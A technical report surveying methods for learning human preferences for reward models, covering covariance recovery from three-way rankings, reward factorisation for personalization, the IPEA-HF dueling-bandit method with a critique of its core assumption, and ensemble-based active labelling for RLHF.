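Counting the unknowns helps explain why pairwise win rates cannot determine the covariances. With n options, there are n(n − 1)/2 win rates but n(n − 1)/2 + n − 2 unknown means and covariances. Three options give 3 win rates for 4 unknowns, and ten options give 45 for 53. The win rates can still provide a good deal of information about the covariances when the means differ, but they provide none when all the means are equal.

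*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that a population's average reward can't be learned from anonymous preferences. An earlier section illustrated this result with two populations. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Chidambaram and colleagues argue that binary labels may not be enough when subpopulations have systematically different preferences, and they recommend ternary feedback. A 50-50 split might also come from people who have no preference but had to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies when data can distinguish these forced choices from lasting differences in taste.

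The theorem applies to pairwise win rates for the population as a whole. If a developer knows that the same person preferred A to B and B to C, and that person's scores didn't change between the two answers, the answers give the ranking A, B, C. Pairwise comparisons can therefore reveal correlations, but only if the dataset records who made each comparison.

### Recovering the covariance from triples

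The proof that three-way data is enough uses the share of people who hold each of the six rankings of three options. The developer can collect rankings directly or calculate these shares from best-of-three choices and pairwise win rates. For example, the people who prefer B to C either put B first or rank the options A, B, C, so the share with the ranking A, B, C is B's win rate against C minus B's share of best-of-three choices. The calculation needs the pairwise win rates because, for three options, the best-of-three shares alone provide only two independent numbers for the four unknowns.

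A triangle makes the argument easier to follow. Put an option at each corner, and let the length of each side be the spread of the score difference between the two options it joins. Options that appeal to the same people are then close together. The cosine of the angle at a corner is the correlation between that option's leads over the other two. The proof recovers the triangle in four steps:

1. Turn each pairwise win rate into a mean difference divided by its spread, by inverting Φ.
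2. Find the angles. With the values from the first step fixed, the share of people who hold certain rankings changes steadily with the angle, so only one angle fits each observed share.
3. Use the angles to get the ratios between the sides, and the values from the first step to get the mean differences on the same scale.
4. Repeat for other sets of three. Triangles that contain the same two options share a side, which puts them all on one scale.

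When the three options are equally popular, an option's share of the best-of-three choices is (180° − its angle) / 360°. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the shares of 0.29, 0.29 and 0.43 correspond to angles of 77°, 77° and 26°. The side between A and B is 0.45 times as long as each of the other two.

The triangle contains everything we can learn from choices, which is less than the full covariance. Adding the same amount to all of a person's scores, or doubling them all, doesn't change that person's choices. Suppose A and B are uncorrelated with variance 1, and C is uncorrelated with both but more divisive, with variance 9. This produces a larger triangle of the same shape, so people would make the same choices as when A and B correlate at 0.8.

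Both descriptions therefore make the same predictions about choices but different predictions about ratings. A person's high numerical rating of A is evidence about B only under the first description.

To get a single answer, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues require each person's scores to average zero and the variances to add up to n. The correlation between A and B is then 0.36, and the correlation of each with C is −0.82. These correlations describe tastes relative to a person's average score for the options in the set, so adding or removing options can change them.

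### How many answers it takes

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues give an algorithm that estimates every mean and covariance to within ε. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of rankings it needs is at most

n² / (ε² × γ^24),

where γ is the share of people who hold the rarest ranking of any three options.

The exponent of 24 makes this bound useless as a practical estimate. Halving γ multiplies the bound by about 17 million. Strong correlations make some rankings rare, because few people will place C between two options they score almost equally. With uncorrelated scores, each ranking of A, B and C has a share of 1/6. At a correlation of 0.8, the rarest has a share of 0.07, which raises the bound by a factor of about 600 million. So the guarantee is weakest for the strongly linked responses that a developer would most like to find. The number of choices actually needed is probably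 far lower, since a hundred were almost enough in the example above, where the means and variances were known.

A matching lower bound shows that the n² and the ε² are unavoidable, because each pair of options must appear together in enough of the triples. To estimate all the covariances among 100 options to within 0.0125, with 95% reliability, a developer needs each pair to appear at least 300 times. Each triple covers three pairs, so this takes about half a million answers.

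This could suit a fixed set of options that many people judge. But a language model keeps writing new responses, so a developer would have to calculate their covariance from their features. Answers about one response would then also help estimate the covariances of others.

### Tests on simulated choices, films, jokes and sushi

In the experiments, the team took six options that a person had scored, revealed the person's ranking of four of them, and predicted which of the other two the person preferred. They compared the logit with probit models fitted to pairs and to triples. They also tested matrix completion, which fills in the missing entries in a matrix of users and ratings. The table gives the median accuracy for some of the settings.

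| Data | Logit | Probit from pairs | Probit from triples | Matrix completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated: equal means, covariances of +1 or −1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Simulated: equal means, random covariances | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Simulated: different means, covariances of +1 or −1 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Simulated: different means, no correlation | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
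| Jokes | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Netflix films with at least 100,000 ratings | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Sushi, where everyone ranked every item | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The first two rows match the theory. With equal means, pairs contain no information about the correlations, and the probit fitted to them does no better than a coin toss. The third row shows that with different means, pairs can be nearly as good as triples. In the fourth row, the true correlations are zero, but the probit fitted to pairs estimates nonzero ones and does worse than the logit, which assumes there are none.

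The same thing happened with real data. The probit fitted to pairs was less accurate than the logit in all 16 combinations of dataset and item description. When fitted to triples, the probit was as accurate as the logit in 14 of the 16, 0.02 more accurate for one version of the sushi data, and 0.01 less accurate for one version of the film data.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute the small gain to strong average effects, meaning that some films are more popular than others. The correlations look sensible. The two *Kill Bill* films correlate at 0.57, and *Independence Day* and *Lost in Translation* at −0.45. But even real correlations can add little to predictions from four ranked items.

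Correlation can matter more when choosing a set of options. If two options are equally popular and their scores have variance 1 and correlation r, a person's favourite of the two scores √((1 − r)/π) higher on average than either one alone. This is 0.56 for uncorrelated options and 0.25 at a correlation of 0.8. Under the logit, the best two-item sushi menu was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, the two with the highest average scores. Under the probit fitted to triples, it was ordinary tuna and sea urchin, which divides people and appeals to those who care less for tuna. More people in the test group had their favourite on the second menu.

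None of these experiments used responses written by a language model. Some of the film tests described each film with numbers from a language model, but the options were films that thousands of people had rated. It is still unknown how strongly people's tastes in responses correlate, and whether knowing this would improve a reward model.

### A few shared dimensions of taste

Matrix completion did well in these tests by keeping track of who gave which rating. Two 2025 methods apply the same idea to language models. They learn a small number of reward functions from many users and describe each user by a list of weights:

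score of response y for user i = w(i) · R(y).

R(y) lists the values of the shared functions for response y, and w(i) lists the weight user i gives each one. If C is the covariance matrix of these weights across users, the covariance between the scores of two responses a and b is R(a)ᵀ C R(b). The method therefore uses a few functions, rather than separate estimates for each pair, to estimate which responses the same people like, and it can do this even for responses that nobody has rated.

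A new user's choices then inform the predictions for every response. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes one user who prefers formal answers and another who prefers casual ones. A single reward model averages their preferences and scores both styles about the same. Suppose half of all users prefer each style, and each user picks their preferred style 95% of the time. After a new user picks one formal answer, the chance that they will pick the formal answer to an unrelated prompt rises from 50% to about 90%.

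PReF, the method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), starts with a table of users' preferences between pairs of responses. A standard matrix factorisation gives initial estimates of the functions and weights, and training then refines both. For a new user, PReF keeps the functions fixed and estimates only the weights. It asks the user about the pair whose score difference is least certain, using the uncertainty measure from the section on dueling bandits. With 15 such questions, it predicted preferences about as well as with more than 40 random ones.

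The team tested PReF on 28 volunteers. Each made 15 comparisons, which PReF used to learn their weights, and then 15 more between a default answer from GPT-4o (a 2024 model) and a version tailored to them. The volunteers preferred the tailored version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. This is the best evidence for PReF, because most of its other tests used language models to simulate users. But some of the gain over the default answer could come from changes that nearly everyone likes. Also showing volunteers answers tailored to somebody else would help show how much of the gain comes from personalization.

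*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version. It learns a linear map from the hidden states of an existing reward model, 4,096 numbers per response, to a few rewards. Each user's weights on these rewards are positive and add up to 1. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for users whose data was not used to learn the map.

| Data | Comparisons per new user | One shared Bradley-Terry model | LoRe |
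|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, very different tastes | 9 | 86.4 | 93.3 |
| Simulated users, similar tastes | 9 | 93.1 | 96.1 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 64.3 | 66.7 |
| PRISM, conversations with participants from 75 countries | about 4 | 61.0 | 71.0 |

The gain on PRISM is surprisingly large for four comparisons per person. Some of it may come from better shared functions, which would help even without personal weights. One could measure how much by giving every new user the average weights. Bose and colleagues find that accuracy rises as new users provide more comparisons, which suggests that the personal weights also contribute.

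Shenfeld and colleagues considered the original PRISM data unusable for their method because different users rated different responses, so they added simulated ratings until each prompt had 50. LoRe could use the original data because it starts from the hidden states of a trained reward model. If two users rate different responses with similar hidden states, their ratings still provide evidence about the same functions. But this makes LoRe depend on the similarities that the reward model learned, which may not match what new users care about.

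Both methods assume that a few dimensions describe most differences in taste. Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than six functions on PRISM, but most of those ratings were simulated. Their other main dataset gave each simulated user two traits drawn from seven attributes. In the LoRe tests, each simulated user's preferences were a weighted sum of ten reward models, so they met the assumption exactly. The results for real people are more informative, and they show gains of 2 to 10 percentage points.

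A taste that the shared functions don't capture causes the same problem as the missing feature discussed in the section on dueling bandits. PReF could hide this problem because it chooses pairs of responses that differ on the functions it already has. If none of those functions measures humour, a difference in humour won't make PReF more likely to choose a pair, even for a user who cares mostly about humour.

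## Borrowing comparisons from similar pairs, with weights estimated by a language model

The methods in the previous section use many people's choices to find links between responses. When few choices are available, a developer can instead use a language model to estimate how relevant the result of one comparison is to another. In one example, researchers told GPT-3.5 that a user strongly preferred a manual SUV to an automatic saloon, and asked how likely the same user was to prefer a second manual SUV to a second automatic saloon. The model's estimate was 0.75.

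*Preference Is More than Comparisons* (Wang, Sun and Li, 2026) uses such answers in a dueling-bandit method called IPEA-HF. For each pair of options, the method records direct comparisons and adds results borrowed from similar pairs, each with a weight w between 0 and 1. It estimates each pair's win probability separately, whereas the Gaussian process in an earlier section gives each option a score. Preferences may therefore contain cycles, provided that one option would beat each of the others more than half the time.

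### How the algorithm borrows results

The program first builds a similarity graph by linking options whose features are alike, which sorts them into groups that may overlap. It then repeats six steps:

1. For every pair of options, calculate an estimated win probability and a margin of error from the direct and borrowed results.
2. List the options that could still be the best, meaning that the upper end of their interval is at least 50% against every opponent. Pick one of them.
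3. As its opponent, pick the option with the highest upper end against it.
4. Ask the user which of the two is better.
5. Combine each option in the first one's group with each option in the second one's group. For each of these related pairs, ask the user or a language model for a weight.
6. From then on, include the related pairs' results in the record of the pair just compared.

If the two options belong to the same group, the program borrows no comparisons. The rule for picking options comes from an older algorithm, RUCB (relative upper confidence bound). A second version of IPEA-HF uses the rule from double Thompson sampling (DTS), which picks options using random draws.

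Suppose a pair has n direct results and m borrowed ones, the borrowed weights add up to W, and the user has made t comparisons in total. Then

estimated win probability = (direct wins + borrowed wins) / (n + W)

margin of error = √(α × ln t × (n + m)) / (n + W),

where the developer sets α to control how cautious the algorithm is. Without borrowed results, these are the ordinary win rate and a margin of √(α ln t / n).

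Each borrowed result adds w to the denominator, and a borrowed win also adds 1 to the numerator. Wang and colleagues weight results this way because they assume that the related pair's win probability is w times the target pair's, so dividing by w recovers the target pair's probability.

For example, an option has won 6 of 10 direct comparisons, and its counterpart in a related pair has won 3 of 5, which are given a weight of 0.8. The estimated win rate is 9/14, or 0.64, and its margin of error is 13% smaller than with the direct results alone. Five more direct results would have made it 18% smaller. The estimate has also risen from 0.60, although both options won 60% of their comparisons.

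### When a borrowed result narrows the interval

A borrowed result adds information but also noise. With n direct results, the margin of error is proportional to 1/√n. After one borrowed result with weight w, it is proportional to √(n + 1)/(n + w). The margin therefore shrinks only if n + w is greater than √(n(n + 1)), or

w > n(√(1 + 1/n) − 1).

The threshold is 0.41 after one direct comparison and 0.49 after ten, and it approaches 0.5 as that number grows. If the record already contains borrowed results, the threshold is slightly less than half the average weight in the record, where each direct result has a weight of 1. For example, a pair with 10 direct results and 90 borrowed ones weighted 0.5 each has a threshold of 0.27.

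The threshold exists because the formula adds strong and weak results as if they were equally reliable. The earlier section's rule for noisy side observations is better because it gives weak results less influence. Under the same assumption about w, that rule makes a borrowed result worth w² direct ones, so even a weak link helps a little. The table shows an original calculation for a pair with ten direct results.

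| Weight of the borrowed result | Worth in direct results, IPEA-HF | Worth in direct results, weighted rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | −0.17 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | −0.54 | 0.04 |

For strong links, the two rules are almost equally good. A weak link at 0.2 costs IPEA-HF the equivalent of half a direct comparison.

### The regret bound and weak links

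In this paper, a round's regret is the average of the two options' regrets, not their sum as in the earlier section on dueling bandits. Wang and colleagues state that the total regret of the RUCB version grows at most in proportion to

K̂² × log T / (smallest weight),

where T is the number of rounds and K̂ is either the number of groups or the size of the largest group, whichever is greater. The theorem assumes that borrowing goes both ways, so if one pair uses another's results, the other uses its results too.

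Consider again 100 responses in five groups of 20. There are 4,950 pairs, of which 4,000 join two different groups. The 400 pairs between any two groups share a single record of results, so the algorithm has 10 records to fill for these pairs instead of 4,000. Pairs within a group don't share results, but according to the proof, only those in the best option's group need many comparisons. Here K̂ is 20, so K̂² is 400, compared with 10,000 if every response were its own group.

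Weak links reduce this gain. The bound depends on the smallest weight in the data, w, so one weak link raises the bound for all pairs. If w is 0.2, the 400 becomes 2,000. The correct figure may be higher, because the proof first limits the number of results per pair by a quantity that contains 1/w², but the final bound contains 1/w, and the change is not explained. With 1/w², the 400 would become 10,000 and the groups would bring no gain. Wang and colleagues recommend borrowing only across strong links.

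### An original check of the central assumption

The assumption that a related pair's win probability is w times the target's leads to a contradiction. The check below is original to this report.

Suppose option i beats option j 60% of the time, and the related pair is m and n, with a weight of 0.8. By the assumption, m beats n 0.8 × 60% = 48% of the time. Likewise, j beats i 40% of the time, so n beats m 0.8 × 40% = 32% of the time. These two figures add up to 80%, but they should add up to 100% because every comparison has a winner. In general, the two probabilities add up to w, so w must be 1. A separate weight for the opposite order doesn't help, because it would have to be 1.3 in this example, and weights can't exceed 1.

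The appendix has the same problem. The proof of the bound on the number of comparisons sets the lower end of the interval for i against j equal to 1 minus the upper end for j against i. This is correct only if the two estimated win probabilities sum to 1. With borrowed results, they sum to (n + m)/(n + W). In the example with 10 direct and 5 borrowed results, the option's estimate is 0.64 and its opponent's is 0.43, for a total of 1.07. The regret bound depends on this step, so the proof covers only links with a weight of 1, where related pairs have identical win probabilities.

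The formula tends to overrate both options in a pair, which can prevent the algorithm from ever settling on the best one. Suppose A is the best option, B and C each beat A 45% of the time, and B and C borrow from each other's comparisons with A at a weight of 0.8. If B and C have been compared with A equally often, each has an estimated chance of beating A of 0.9/1.8, or 50%. If one has been compared with A less often, its estimate is above 50%. Leaving aside chance variation, at least one of the two always appears to be as good as A, so the algorithm keeps comparing them and loses at least 0.025 per round however long it runs.

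A small change would remove the contradiction. Assume instead that the related pair's lead over 50% is w times the target's lead:

related win probability − ½ = w × (target win probability − ½).

The estimate then becomes

½ + (all wins − (n + m)/2) / (n + W).

The values for the two orders now always add up to 1, and the margin of error and the threshold for useful borrowing stay the same. In the example with B and C, both estimates would be 44%, and the algorithm could eventually rule them out. The new assumption can be true for weights below 1, though this doesn't show that it describes real preferences.

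### Tests with simulated users

All the experiments used simulated verdicts. Every algorithm ran ten times on each test.

| Test | Options | Basis of the verdicts | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 10 types | Rankings by 5,000 people | 2,000 |
| Cars | 10 models | Rankings by 60 people in the US | 2,000 |
| DTLZ2 and DTLZ7, two standard problems with several competing goals | 100 solutions each | Closeness to a randomly chosen solution | 200 |
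| Language-model responses | 20 for each of 5 prompts | A reward model based on GPT-2 | 2,000 |

Wang and colleagues compared the two versions of IPEA-HF with five other algorithms. RUCB and DTS learn about each pair only from that pair's results. MaxInP, COLSTIM and VACDB fit a Bradley-Terry model whose scores depend on the options' features.

The paper plots regret but gives no totals. On sushi and cars, RUCB and DTS did better than the three feature-based algorithms, and borrowing improved on both. Wang and colleagues attribute the feature-based algorithms' poor results to a wrong model of how features determine preferences. VACDB's regret kept rising steadily, which suggests that it had settled on a poor choice.

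With 100 options and only 200 comparisons, RUCB and DTS did poorly, and the RUCB version of IPEA-HF did better than the DTS version. The paper also reports how many different pairs each algorithm tried over 2,000 comparisons, apparently the total from ten runs of 200.

| Algorithm | Different pairs, DTLZ2 | Different pairs, DTLZ7 |
|---|---|---|
| RUCB | 1,651 | 1,650 |
| DTS | 1,658 | 1,668 |
| IPEA-HF with DTS | 1,496 | 1,568 |
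| IPEA-HF with RUCB | 1,020 | 875 |
| VACDB | 687 | 484 |
| COLSTIM | 351 | 171 |
| MaxInP | 83 | 89 |

Drawing 2,000 pairs at random from the 4,950 would give about 1,645 different ones. RUCB and DTS were therefore choosing almost at random, as expected when each run let them try at most 4% of the pairs. The DTS version of IPEA-HF was not much more selective. The RUCB version had begun to concentrate on some pairs but still tried many more than the feature-based algorithms did.

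For language-model responses, only DTS and the DTS version of IPEA-HF were reasonably efficient, and both versions of IPEA-HF beat the algorithms they were built on. Here IPEA-HF could also use a comparison between two answers to one prompt to inform a comparison between a similar pair of answers to another prompt, whereas RUCB and DTS kept a separate record for each prompt.

The setup for this test partly follows *Neural Dueling Bandits*, but the baselines do not include that paper's neural algorithm. This omission is important because a neural network would be the natural competitor if the feature-based algorithms' models were too simple to do well.

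The experiments support the claim that borrowing can speed up RUCB and DTS, but they don't show that the language model's weights are responsible. Giving every link the same weight, or shuffling the weights among the links, would test this. Another useful baseline would use the language model's guesses about the user's preferences directly, without any borrowing. The theorem requires α to be above 0.5, but the main experiments used 0.1, which makes the margins of error less than half as wide as any the theorem allows.

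Borrowing also requires many annotations. In the response test, the program stored 2,732 links with one measure of similarity and 26,960 with another, while the simulated user made 2,000 comparisons. For the two problems with 100 solutions, it stored 3.3 million and 4.3 million links. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of possible links can be very large and suggest finding ways to narrow the search. For now, the method saves human comparisons only if the annotations come from a much cheaper source.

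### What the language model's answers measure

The annotator was GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model when the paper appeared. The researchers gave it descriptions of four items, A to D, and told it to assume that the user strongly preferred A to B. They asked it to score from 0 to 1 how that preference affects the likelihood that the user prefers C to D.

The formula needs a weight, not a likelihood. If the first result is irrelevant to the second, and C and D are equally popular, the sensible estimate of the likelihood is 0.5. The correct weight is 0, but the program would use 0.5, which is always just above the threshold for narrowing the interval. Suppose a pair has 10 direct results, 5 of them wins, and borrows 100 irrelevant results, 50 of them wins. With a weight of 0.5, the estimated win probability is 55/60, or 92%, in both orders, and the margin of error falls by 45%.

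The answer can also be high because C is popular. Nearly anyone might prefer fatty tuna to a cucumber roll, whatever they thought of A and B. In the paper's sushi example, A and C are both shrimp, B is eel and D is salmon roe. GPT-3.5 gave a score of 0.8, partly because shrimp sells well. The question given to the model wrongly described shrimp as a blue-skinned fish and salmon roe as squid or octopus.

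The question also concerns a single user, while the simulated verdicts followed a group's average win rates. One person's preference for A over B can be good evidence of how that person compares C and D, even if the two pairs have quite different win rates across the population. The formula, however, requires the relation between those win rates.

### Can direct comparisons correct a wrong weight?

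Wang and colleagues accept that annotations may contain errors, especially when they come from a language model. They reply that a borrowed result always has less influence than a direct one, and that its influence shrinks as direct results accumulate. They add that the algorithm recovers from early mistakes by refining or discarding the estimated links over time.

The first part of the reply is correct for a fixed number of borrowed results. Suppose the best option beats a rival 60% of the time, but the program has borrowed 50 results from a similar pair in which the best option's counterpart won 5. With a weight of 0.8, these count as 4 wins in 40 comparisons. After 50 direct comparisons, of which the best option won 30, its estimated win probability is 34/90, or 38%. If direct results continue at the same rate, the estimate passes 50% after a total of 160 direct comparisons.

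However, the algorithm may not collect those 150. At round 2,000, with α = 0.1, the upper end of the interval is 49%, so the best option no longer counts as a possible winner. The algorithm would then normally stop comparing it with this rival. The margin of error grows with ln t, but so slowly that the upper end would not return to 50% until about round 22,000, unless new results changed the estimate. Without the borrowed results, the interval at round 2,000 would run from 48% to 72%, and the best option would still count as a possible winner.

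Borrowed results can also accumulate as fast as direct ones. In the example with B and C, every comparison of B with A adds a borrowed result to C's record, and every comparison of C with A adds one to B's. So direct results never dominate both records, and the bias remains.

The published pseudocode adds weights after each comparison but has no step that checks a weight against the results or removes it. It does include an optional step that updates the similarity graph with other kinds of feedback. In principle, a simple check could compare the win rates of two linked pairs once both have enough direct results, and lower the weight if the rates disagree. This would require collecting the direct results that borrowing is meant to make unnecessary, but a developer could run the check on a random sample of links.

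Wang and colleagues list the lack of explicit safeguards against biased annotations as one of the method's limitations. They also criticise feature-based algorithms for producing intervals that can exclude the true value when the model is wrong. IPEA-HF does not model how features determine scores, but its intervals can also exclude the true value when the weights are wrong.

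## A reward model that tracks its own uncertainty

The method in the previous section needs an explicit weight for every link between two comparisons. A neural reward model doesn't store these link weights. It turns each response into an embedding, the long list of numbers called a hidden state in the first section, and a label on one response changes the scores of others with similar embeddings. But the developer can't tell from the scores alone which ones the labels have informed and which are still guesses.

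In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind track the reward model's uncertainty by training 100 small scoring networks on top of one language model. If the networks disagree about a comparison, the labels so far haven't settled it, so the algorithm asks a rater. The team reports matching a standard form of RLHF with less than a tenth of the labels.

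### How training creates the overlap

The first section's formula for how one label changes an unrated response's score applies when training updates only the final linear layer. When training updates the whole network, the formula holds approximately if the gradient of each response's score replaces its embedding. This gradient lists how much the score would change with a slight change in each parameter.

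The gradients depend on the parameters, so the overlap changes as the network learns. Suppose the network at first barely distinguishes answers with real sources from answers with invented ones. A label that favours real sources then has almost the same effect on the scores of both kinds. As more such labels arrive, training separates the two kinds in the embedding, so each later label about sources raises the scores of one kind and lowers those of the other.

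### Why one score per response is not enough

A reward model may predict that A beats C 50% of the time because raters are split or because it had no relevant labels. The prediction is the same in both cases, but another label would add little information in the first and a lot in the second.

Several reward models that all fit the existing labels can separate the two cases. The table gives an invented example with four models.

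| | A beats C | B beats C | D beats C | E beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Model 2 | 90% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Model 3 | 10% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Model 4 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

All four models predict that raters are split over E. Their predictions differ for A, B and D, but any model that predicts a preference for A also predicts one for B. If a rater prefers A to C, Bayes' rule makes models 1 and 2 nine times as credible as models 3 and 4. The weighted average of the predictions rises to 82% for both A and B and stays at 50% for D and E.

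A model with one score per response could match the averages in the last row, but it would treat the four results as independent. It would give a 25% chance that A and B both beat C, whereas the four models together give 41%. The predictions differ only when they cover several labels at once.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues found this pattern in practice in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024). They trained a single-score reward model and an ensemble of ten networks on 40,000 comparisons each. The two predicted individual labels about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at predicting labels jointly.

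### One language model and 200 small networks

Asghari and colleagues use an epistemic neural network. "Epistemic" uncertainty comes from a lack of data, unlike the uncertainty that comes from raters disagreeing with each other. Besides the prompt and the response, the network takes a third input, an index from 0 to 100, which selects one of 101 ways of scoring the response. It has three parts:

- The backbone is a language model without its final word-predicting layer. It turns the prompt and response into an embedding.
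- The main head, at index 0, turns the embedding into the ordinary reward. It has two hidden layers of 1,024 units each.
- Each index from 1 to 100 selects one member of the ensemble, which consists of a small "prior" network and a larger trainable network. The member's score includes the outputs of both.

All these heads start with random weights, and training never changes those of the prior networks. Suppose two prior networks give A a lead over C of +2 and −2, and the labels imply a lead of 1. The trainable networks learn to add −1 and +3, so both members predict a lead of 1. For a response unlike any that raters have seen, training has made no such correction, and the members' predictions still differ.

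Every network receives the same embedding, so a network that scores one response highly will usually also give a high score to a response with a similar embedding. The covariance of two responses' scores across the networks therefore serves the same purpose as the 0.8 in the first section, without anyone having to choose it.

A larger ensemble measures disagreement more precisely. If the members' scores follow a normal distribution, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 47% of the true variance with ten members and 14% with a hundred. Asghari and colleagues say the extra parameters amount to well under 5% of the language model's nine billion.

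### Choosing which pair to label

For each prompt, the language model writes sixteen responses, which form 120 possible pairs. Each of the 100 members predicts the probability that the first response in a pair would win. The algorithm sends the rater the pair whose predictions have the highest variance.

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a remark about water in food is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." In a second example, about a 1933 order on gold, both responses in the highest-variance pair gave the same reason for the order but explained it differently. The researchers made these examples with the initial networks, before any labels, so all the disagreement comes from random weights. The examples therefore mainly reflect how far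 apart the backbone places two responses.

The rule depends only on uncertainty about the pair shown. A label on that pair also improves estimates for other responses, because it helps show which members are right and each member scores every response. But the rule doesn't favor pairs whose labels would improve many of these estimates.

An original calculation shows how much this can matter. If one weights the members by Bayes' rule, a label on one pair reduces the variance of the prediction for another pair by an average of

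(covariance of the two predictions)² / (m × (1 − m)),

where m is the average predicted probability for the labelled pair. Suppose the algorithm has two candidate pairs for a prompt. For the first, half of the members predict 90% and half 10%, and this disagreement has no connection with any other pair. For the second, half predict 80% and half 20%, and the same members disagree in the same way about 100 pairs elsewhere.

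| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Variance, which the rule maximises | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Expected reduction for the pair itself | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Expected reduction for all 101 related pairs | – | 3.27 |

The rule chooses the first pair, although a label on the second would remove about 32 times as much variance in total. The ensemble already provides the covariances that a better rule would need. Using them would take more computation, and the developer would have to decide which other responses matter.

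### Updating both models after every 64 choices

Standard RLHF collects all its labels before training. Asghari and colleagues instead update both models after each batch of 64 prompts, with one choice per prompt:

1. Update the main head and the backbone with the Bradley-Terry loss.
2. Hold the backbone fixed and update each of the 100 trainable networks on the same choices.
3. Update the language model on the pairs that the rater compared, and on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen responses to each prompt.
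4. Have the language model write sixteen responses to each of 64 new prompts, and update it on the two highest- and two lowest-scoring ones.

The language model therefore trains on up to 512 responses per batch, and the rater has seen 128 of them. The reward model supplies the training signal for every response, including those the rater compared.

A response that the reward model predicts will win with probability p gets a signal of p − ½ + ε. At p = 0.7, the favored response gets 0.2 + ε and the other gets −0.2 + ε. The researchers call the small positive number ε an "affirmative nudge". It prevents a failure they saw in earlier online methods, where performance rose and then collapsed. A penalty also keeps the language model close to a moving average of its recent versions.

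### Measured and projected savings

The language model was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma, an open-weight model from 2024. A simulated rater, rather than people, chose between responses during the experiment. The rater was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It scored both responses and picked the winner at random, using the Bradley-Terry probabilities given by the scores.

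The team had 200,000 training prompts on topics such as coding, science and summarisation. Another 1,000 served for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation. They compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Source of the responses for labelling | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Starting model | Once, after all the labels |
| Periodic RLHF | Latest model | Retraining from the start every 25,600 choices |
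| Online RLHF | Current model, two of sixteen at random | Every 64 choices |
| Information-directed exploration | Current model, the pair with the most disagreement | Every 64 choices |

The measure of success was the average probability that the simulated rater would prefer the trained model's answer to the starting model's. Information-directed exploration matched offline RLHF with fewer than 20,000 choices instead of 200,000, a measured reduction of more than a factor of ten.

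The saving comes from the whole procedure. Online RLHF without an ensemble also did much better than offline RLHF. The gap between the two online versions best indicates what choosing pairs by disagreement adds, but Asghari and colleagues don't say how many labels choosing them this way saves.

The paper also projects a saving of a factor of 1,000, with one million choices doing the work of one billion. For this, the researchers fitted the curve

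win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to the results of each algorithm, where n is the number of choices and a and b are constants. One billion choices is 5,000 times more than the number of training prompts. Taken with the measured result, the projection implies that offline RLHF needs about 4.5 times as many choices whenever the new algorithm's number doubles. If the true factor were 3.5, the saving at one million choices would be about 235 instead of 1,000. The measured results can't rule out such a difference so far beyond the data.

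### Earlier ways of choosing labels

In the 2024 study, Dwaracherla and colleagues kept the language model, Gemini Nano, fixed and trained only small networks on its embeddings. They tested each reward model by having it pick the best of 100 responses. The simulated rater was a reward model based on Gemini Pro.

They compared the variance rule, which they called "infomax", with double Thompson sampling, which picks one random member's favourite response and then another's, drawing again if the two are the same. Double Thompson sampling needed only about 3,000 labels to match the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000. Infomax did well early on but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept using labels to reduce uncertainty about responses that were clearly poor.

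The 2026 algorithm nevertheless uses the infomax rule, possibly because its language model improves during training and so produces fewer poor candidates. But Asghari and colleagues don't report a comparison with double Thompson sampling.

A different weakness appears when a developer chooses many comparisons to label at once. The most uncertain ones may all involve the same doubt, so labeling one would make the other labels redundant. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, found that only about 70% of the prompts were distinct in batches chosen by uncertainty alone. On comparisons of Reddit summaries, choosing by uncertainty alone was no better than choosing at random.

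Their method, BAL-PM, scores each candidate by

uncertainty + β × entropy of the chosen prompts,

where β sets the balance between the two. Entropy is high when the chosen prompts are spread widely across the language model's embedding space. Choosing a prompt immediately lowers the scores of its neighbours, even before a rater has answered. The first chosen neighbour lowers a prompt's entropy score the most, the second lowers it half as much and the third a third as much.

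BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on the Reddit data and 68% fewer on news summaries, a type of text absent from training. These reductions, by factors of about 1.5 and 3.1, are well below the later factor of ten, but Melo and colleagues used real human labels and measured only how well the reward model predicted them. The entropy term treats all distances in the embedding as equally important, so nonsensical prompts could score highly just because they are far apart.

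In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) replace the ensemble with one reward model and a formula for its uncertainty. They treat only the weights of the model's last layer, about 512 numbers, as uncertain. The curvature of the loss gives the covariance of these weights, much as the information matrix did for hand-written features. To choose each pair, the algorithm draws a random set of weights and takes the response that scores highest under them. It then picks the second response for its strength, for uncertainty about which of the two will be preferred, or for a mixture of both.

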